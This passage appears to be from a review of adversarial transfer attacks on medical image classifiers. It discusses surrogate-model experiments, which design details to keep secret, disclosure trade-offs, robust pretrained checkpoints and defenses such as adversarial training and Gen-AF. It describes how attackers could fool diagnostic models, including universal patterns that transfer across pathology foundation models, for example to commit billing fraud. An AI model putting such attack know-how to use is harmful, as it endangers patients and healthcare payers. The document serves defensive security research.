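| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Inception-v3, DenseNet-121, a newer convolutional network, a transformer |
| Starting weights | ImageNet, random |
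| Training images | Half of hospital A's patients, the other half, an equally large set from hospital B |
| Training runs | Five, with different random seeds |

This gives 4 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 120 networks. The 40 trained on the first half of hospital A's patients would be the targets, and each would be attacked using each of the other 119 networks as a surrogate, for 4,760 pairs per attack method. Training another 40 targets on a tenth of the first half would separate the effect of a small training set from that of private images. The X-rays under attack should come from hospital A patients who are in none of the training sets.

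Repeated training runs are essential for separating a fully matched surrogate from the target itself. Alecci and colleagues trained only one network per configuration, so the only surrogate that matched the target in every respect was the target, which made the attack white-box. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) likewise treats a shared dataset and architecture as the white-box case. With five runs per configuration, each target would have four surrogates that differ from it only in their final weights.

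The same network would appear in many pairs, so the 4,760 results would not be independent. To calculate confidence intervals, the researchers should resample whole networks as well as patients. If results varied as much between retraining runs as in the illustration above, five independent pairs for each architecture would reduce the margin for an effect averaged over two architectures from ±0.10 to about ±0.04.

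Future studies should use several perturbation budgets, including some small enough to keep the AUC above zero, and add a targeted attack that aims for one finding. Besides the AUC, they could report how far each attack moves the target model's raw score, which has no lower limit.

The hardest part may be training a transformer from random weights. If the transformer diagnosed unaltered X-rays poorly, the researchers could not separate the effect of its random initialization from the effect of its low accuracy. They would then need more training images for that part of the comparison.

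## What developers can change or keep secret

Bortsova and colleagues advise developers of classifiers for clinical use to ask whether users might have a motive to manipulate the system's output and whether they could alter its input images without anyone noticing. A clinic that profits from false positives and submits its own X-rays meets both conditions. When both hold, they recommend explicit defenses against adversarial images, secrecy about the design, and less use of standard parts that an attacker can copy.

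### What to withhold and what to publish

The details to withhold from the public are the architecture, the starting weights, the names of any public datasets, and specifics about the patients, scanners and imaging protocols behind the training data. Bortsova and colleagues also suggest using customized architectures instead of popular ones, random initialization instead of ImageNet weights, and fewer public images. These design changes are worth making only alongside explicit defenses, and only if they do not make the classifier much worse or greatly slow its development.

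They recommend that developers still publish their test methods and describe the test data, because keeping these secret would make it harder to ensure that the system is safe. But when a company privately tests a closed product's resistance to attack, they advise against publishing which attacks it tried and with what settings.

If a developer trains a skin classifier on ISIC 2019, keeps that secret, and reports its accuracy on HAM10000, readers cannot tell that the classifier was trained on the test images, which ISIC 2019 contains. When the training data is private, other researchers also cannot retrain the classifier to check the result.

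Keeping the starting weights secret also helps little if they came from ImageNet, because most successful medical classifiers have started from ImageNet weights and an attacker would guess them anyway. Hiding the architecture helps more, but attacks between pretrained networks with different architectures still did considerable damage on retinal photographs and chest X-rays.

### The price of random initialization

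Random initialization reduces accuracy more on some tasks than on others. In Bortsova and colleagues' main experiment, the pretrained retinal classifier had an AUC of 0.94, meaning that it scored a healthy eye above a diseased one in 6% of pairs. Without pretraining, it did so in 14% of pairs. With a tenth of the training images, the rate was 12% with pretraining and 39% without. The loss of accuracy was much smaller on chest X-rays, and there was none on pathology images. Minagi and colleagues' skin-lesion network was also less accurate without pretraining.

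A rough calculation shows when the protection might be worth this price. Suppose an attacker with the target's architecture and training images alters every image during a fraction q of the classifier's working time, and always uses the more damaging kind of surrogate. For the retinal classifier, random initialization gives the higher average AUC if

$$0.86(1-q)+0.44q > 0.94(1-q)+0.00q$$

which is true when q is above about 15%. The threshold for chest X-rays is also about 15%. For pathology images, random initialization never pays, because it leaves the target weaker under attack and no better without one. Few hospitals would expect attacks on that scale. However, an average treats all errors alike, and a developer might reasonably accept some ordinary errors to prevent a few costly frauds.

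A customized architecture can require the same sacrifice, because no public checkpoint would fit it. The developer would have to start from random weights or train the new architecture on ImageNet first. Privately pretraining a standard architecture from new random weights might be a useful compromise. It should keep most of the accuracy gained from ImageNet and would remove the shared starting weights, though not the shared ImageNet features. Nobody appears to have tested whether this protects a medical classifier.

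### Explicit defenses

The best-known explicit defense is adversarial training. At each training step, the developer computes a perturbation that raises the network's loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y\big)\right]$$

The symbols are those of the attack formulas, and 𝔼 is the average over the training images.

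According to the *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023), adversarial training makes medical classifiers much more robust but slightly less accurate on unaltered images. In *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025), Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues combined robust training with data augmentation, which means training on varied versions of each image. They report that their method resisted attacks better than six alternatives on mammograms, X-rays and ultrasounds, while keeping high accuracy on unaltered images.

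Bortsova and colleagues consider all existing defenses only partly effective. They add that a network's uncertainty or an inconsistent explanation of its prediction can help reveal an altered image, but an attacker who expects these checks can design the perturbation to pass them.

### The case against relying on secrecy

Security engineers have long assumed that attackers will learn how a system works, a rule known as Kerckhoffs' principle. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply it to adversarial examples in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, arguing that researchers should test a defense against an attacker who knows it completely and has adapted the attack to it. A classifier that withstands such an attacker will also withstand one who knows less, but the reverse does not follow. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets a lower minimum: the attacker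 should know the architecture and training algorithm and be able to query the model.

Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a small secret, as cryptographers do with a key. The secret must be easy to replace if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying the system. Random numbers newly generated for each image can meet both conditions.

The secrets that Bortsova and colleagues recommend fit these conditions poorly. If the architecture or starting weights leaked, the developer would have to train and validate a new classifier. Su and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who can query a system might also identify its architecture from the adversarial images that fool it.

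The two groups are partly answering different questions. Carlini and colleagues ask how badly a defense can fail, while Bortsova and colleagues estimate what a real attacker with incomplete knowledge could do. A manufacturer could reasonably withhold design details as an extra obstacle, but it should also test the classifier as if the attacker knew them, because a former employee could reveal the architecture and undo any protection that depends on its secrecy.

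### Who needs to know the design

A hospital needs to know whether the training data included patients and scanners like its own, but Bortsova and colleagues would keep this information from the public. Regulators and independent testers may need the full design to find errors the developer missed.

The advice concerns public information, so a developer could give these details to a regulator or tester in confidence. The developer would still have to publish whatever the law requires. Sharing the details confidentially with hospitals is less secure. Bortsova and colleagues warn that fraud may come from people inside the healthcare system, so a manual available only to customers could still reach an attacker.

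### A measured cost of disclosure

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) measures what an attacker gains from learning whether the target has an explicit defense. The experiments used nine transfer attacks and 181 models trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, 18 of them as surrogates. The perturbation budget was 8 gray levels for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet, on the 0–255 scale.

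Attackers usually did better when the surrogate matched the target. On CIFAR-10, undefended targets misclassified an average of 77.41% of images altered on undefended surrogates, but 26.83% of those altered on a defended surrogate of middling robustness. Defended targets misclassified 14.82% of images altered on undefended surrogates and 21.28% of those altered on the defended surrogate, compared with 12.28% of unaltered images.

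Fenaux and colleagues then treated the choice of model as a game. If the developer announces its choice, the attacker can pick the best surrogate in response. Otherwise, both must choose without knowing the other's choice. The table shows the target's error rate on ImageNet for one of the attacks, VNI-FGSM.

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
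| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A developer who had to announce its choice would use a defended model and accept an error rate of 36.41%. A secretive developer can do slightly better by choosing at random. If it uses an undefended model with probability q, the attacker's two options do equal damage when

$$58.16q+30.01(1-q)=34.84q+36.41(1-q)$$

This gives q = 0.215 and an expected error rate of 36.07%, so disclosure raises the expected error rate by 0.34 percentage points. Disclosure helped the attacker in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the attacks, disclosure did not change the expected error rate on CIFAR-10 and raised it by 0.18 points on ImageNet.

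Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can conflict with security, although in their results, revealing this one fact appears to reduce security only slightly. However, they tested no medical models and did not examine what an attacker gains from learning the starting weights, architecture or training data.

Applying the same reasoning to Bortsova and colleagues' results gives a rough estimate for starting weights in medical classifiers. The table covers the case where the attacker already has the target's architecture and training images, and the developer cares only about the AUC under attack.

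| | Retina | Chest X-ray | Pathology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best announced choice | Random weights | Random weights | ImageNet weights |
| AUC under attack, choice announced | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Chance of using ImageNet weights, choice secret | 19% | 38% | 100% |
| AUC under attack, choice secret | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

Keeping the choice of starting weights secret therefore gains the developer about 0.07 on retinal photographs, 0.03 on chest X-rays and nothing on pathology images. To get the retinal benefit, the developer would have to use random initialization four times out of five, which would lower the expected AUC on unaltered images by about 0.06 compared with always using ImageNet weights. A developer who always uses ImageNet weights gains nothing from hiding this if the attacker guesses correctly.

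### Checkpoints trained on medical images

Developers who want the benefits of pretraining have several alternatives to ordinary ImageNet weights. Hardly any have undergone the test that matters here.

| Alternative | Main cost | Transfer attacks on medical targets |
|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet weights | Longer fine-tuning | No test found |
| Self-supervised medical weights | Many medical images, for whoever trains the checkpoint | Tested on pathology models with frozen layers |
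| Adversarially trained ImageNet weights | Often lower accuracy on unaltered images | No test found |
| Fine-tuning designed to remove inherited weaknesses | Additional adversarial training | No test found |

RadImageNet is a collection of radiology images that developers can use for pretraining instead of everyday photographs. *Source Matters* (2024) found that networks pretrained on RadImageNet and ImageNet had similar AUCs on ordinary test images, but the RadImageNet networks relied less on shortcuts, such as a tag in the image that often appears with a disease. When the tag became misleading on chest X-rays, the AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.02 with ImageNet weights and to 0.22 with RadImageNet weights. The RadImageNet networks trained for an average of 141 epochs, compared with 72 for the ImageNet networks.

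A network with this kind of robustness may still be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. It can ignore a misleading tag and still respond to tiny, coordinated changes across thousands of pixels. The advantage also did not hold in every case, since both kinds of network relied heavily on image noise in X-rays.

Self-supervised pretraining has shown similar promise. Navarro, Watanabe and colleagues (2021) report in *Evaluating the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging* that it produced more robust networks than fully supervised training for detecting pneumonia on X-rays and outlining organs on CT scans. This finding does not establish how easily an attack transfers between models at two hospitals that use the same self-supervised checkpoint.

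*Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* reports an attack that uses one fixed pattern computed on the public model UNI2-h. The pattern reduced the accuracy of a nine-class tissue classifier built on UNI2-h from 97.37% to 12.27%, close to chance. It also reduced accuracy from 97.23% to 25.52% for a classifier built on Virchow2 and from 96.42% to 48.69% for one built on Prov-GigaPath, although neither model was used to compute the pattern. Random noise within the same limits had almost no effect.

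The attack needed only 900 images and about 13 minutes on one consumer graphics card. But its perturbation budget was 20 gray levels on the 0–255 scale, nearly eight times Bortsova and colleagues' main budget. The researchers warn that even proprietary diagnostic systems could be vulnerable, and they call for mandatory robustness tests before deployment. Their targets were public models with simple classifiers on top, so the result is weaker evidence about a commercial product whose developer has fine-tuned every layer.

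If many hospitals started from the same RadImageNet or pathology weights, an attacker could download those weights too, and the target and attacker would again share a starting point. This is an inference for fully fine-tuned classifiers. The medical features might be harder to disrupt than ImageNet features, but they would suit the diagnostic task better, so fine-tuning might change them less and leave the target closer to the public weights. An unpublished medical checkpoint would avoid the shared weights, but attacks transferred from UNI2-h to Virchow2, which shows that separately trained models can still share a weakness.

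### Robust checkpoints and the attackers who download them

In *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021) found that fine-tuned networks inherit vulnerable features from ordinary ImageNet weights, and proposed a more robust form of ImageNet pretraining. Developers could also apply adversarial training during pretraining and publish the resulting checkpoint.

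It is unknown whether this would stop transfer attacks on medical classifiers. Bortsova and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Hendrycks and colleagues in which adversarial ImageNet pretraining substantially improved white-box robustness. That study also used adversarial training during fine-tuning, so it does not show what happens when a hospital fine-tunes a robust checkpoint without adversarial training.

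Bortsova and colleagues suggest that a network could learn robustness from ImageNet that it could not learn from a hospital's own images, because ImageNet is larger and more varied than most medical datasets. But they also caution that if shared pretraining of any kind brings two networks' decision boundaries closer together, sharing a robust checkpoint could help attacks transfer between them.

Experiments on everyday photographs give some support to the second concern. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) compared 36 architectures adversarially trained on ImageNet with ordinary versions of the same networks. Its main transfer test used small networks as surrogates and larger ones as targets, with 2,000 images and a budget of 16 gray levels on the 0–255 scale. The table gives the targets' average accuracy under attack, so lower values mean stronger attacks.

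| Surrogate | Adversarially trained target | Ordinary target |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Adversarial training protected targets well from ordinary surrogates, but not from surrogates that were also adversarially trained. Awad and colleagues suggest that it makes networks rely on recognizable parts of an object, such as an ostrich's head and legs, instead of fine textures. Because many networks use those parts, a perturbation that disrupts them works against many networks. They base this on maps of which pixels influenced the predictions, which illustrate the idea but do not prove it.

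Fenaux and colleagues agree that defended surrogates work better against defended targets, but they found that undefended surrogates work better against undefended targets. On ImageNet, undefended targets misclassified 57.43% of images altered using undefended surrogates, but only 32.38% of those altered using the moderately robust defended surrogate. The difference in budgets or the type of defense may explain the disagreement. Awad and colleagues trained their networks to resist changes of only 2 gray levels on the 0–255 scale, and such mildly robust networks may make better all-purpose surrogates than more heavily defended ones.

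A public robust checkpoint could therefore help both hospitals and attackers. A hospital's classifier fine-tuned from it might resist attacks made on ordinary ImageNet surrogates, but an attacker could download and fine-tune the same checkpoint. Keeping robust checkpoints trained on everyday images private would now achieve little, because many are already public, and it would deprive small hospitals of a possible defense. Awad and colleagues argue that robustness tests should also measure how well attacks made on a model transfer to other models. The publisher of a robust medical checkpoint could do this by fine-tuning two copies on data from different patients and measuring how often attacks made on each copy fool the other.

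### Fine-tuning that tries to remove inherited weaknesses

A developer can also keep the public checkpoint but fine-tune it differently. In *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) first tested common defenses on a traffic-sign classifier built on a network pretrained on ImageNet. They used two attacks built from the public model: Ban and Dong's fixed pattern and the generator attack that Zhou, Hu and colleagues published in 2023.

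None of the defenses worked well. The researchers tried 19 ways of degrading the image, including blur and compression, but the generator attack succeeded more than 40% of the time even at the highest setting. Removing network weights weakened the attacks slightly, but only once at least 60% were gone, and by then accuracy had dropped by nearly 30%. Adversarially training only the final layer left average attack success rates above 50%, because the attacker still had an exact copy of all the layers beneath it. Adversarially training the whole network helped somewhat but noticeably reduced accuracy on unaltered images.

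Their own method, Gen-AF, works in two stages:

1. The developer adversarially trains the whole network, with a much lower learning rate for the pretrained layers than for the new classifier. An extra term in the loss keeps images in roughly the same positions relative to one another in the network's features, so that the network does not forget what it learned in pretraining.
2. The developer measures how much each layer contributes to robustness, freezes the important layers, and trains the least important ones on unaltered images to recover accuracy.

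Zhou and colleagues tested Gen-AF on ten pretraining methods and six sets of everyday images. For models pretrained on CIFAR-10, average accuracy under the generator attack ranged from 65.35% to 87.38%, depending on the pretraining method.

The benefit of Gen-AF is hard to judge from this baseline. With one ImageNet model, ordinary training gave 65.01% accuracy on unaltered animal photographs, while Gen-AF gave 91.11% on photographs altered by a universal attack. Robustness alone should not make a network more accurate on altered images than an ordinarily trained network is on unaltered ones. The two networks may have received different amounts of training, or the accuracies may not be directly comparable.

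The low learning rate could also help a better-informed attacker. It keeps the pretrained layers close to the public checkpoint, which preserves accuracy but may preserve some of the similarity that helps attacks transfer. By Carlini and colleagues' standard, a medical test of Gen-AF should include an attacker who fine-tunes a surrogate from the same checkpoint with the same method. It should also compare Gen-AF with ordinary fine-tuning of the same layers for the same number of epochs, and report both models' AUC on unaltered images.
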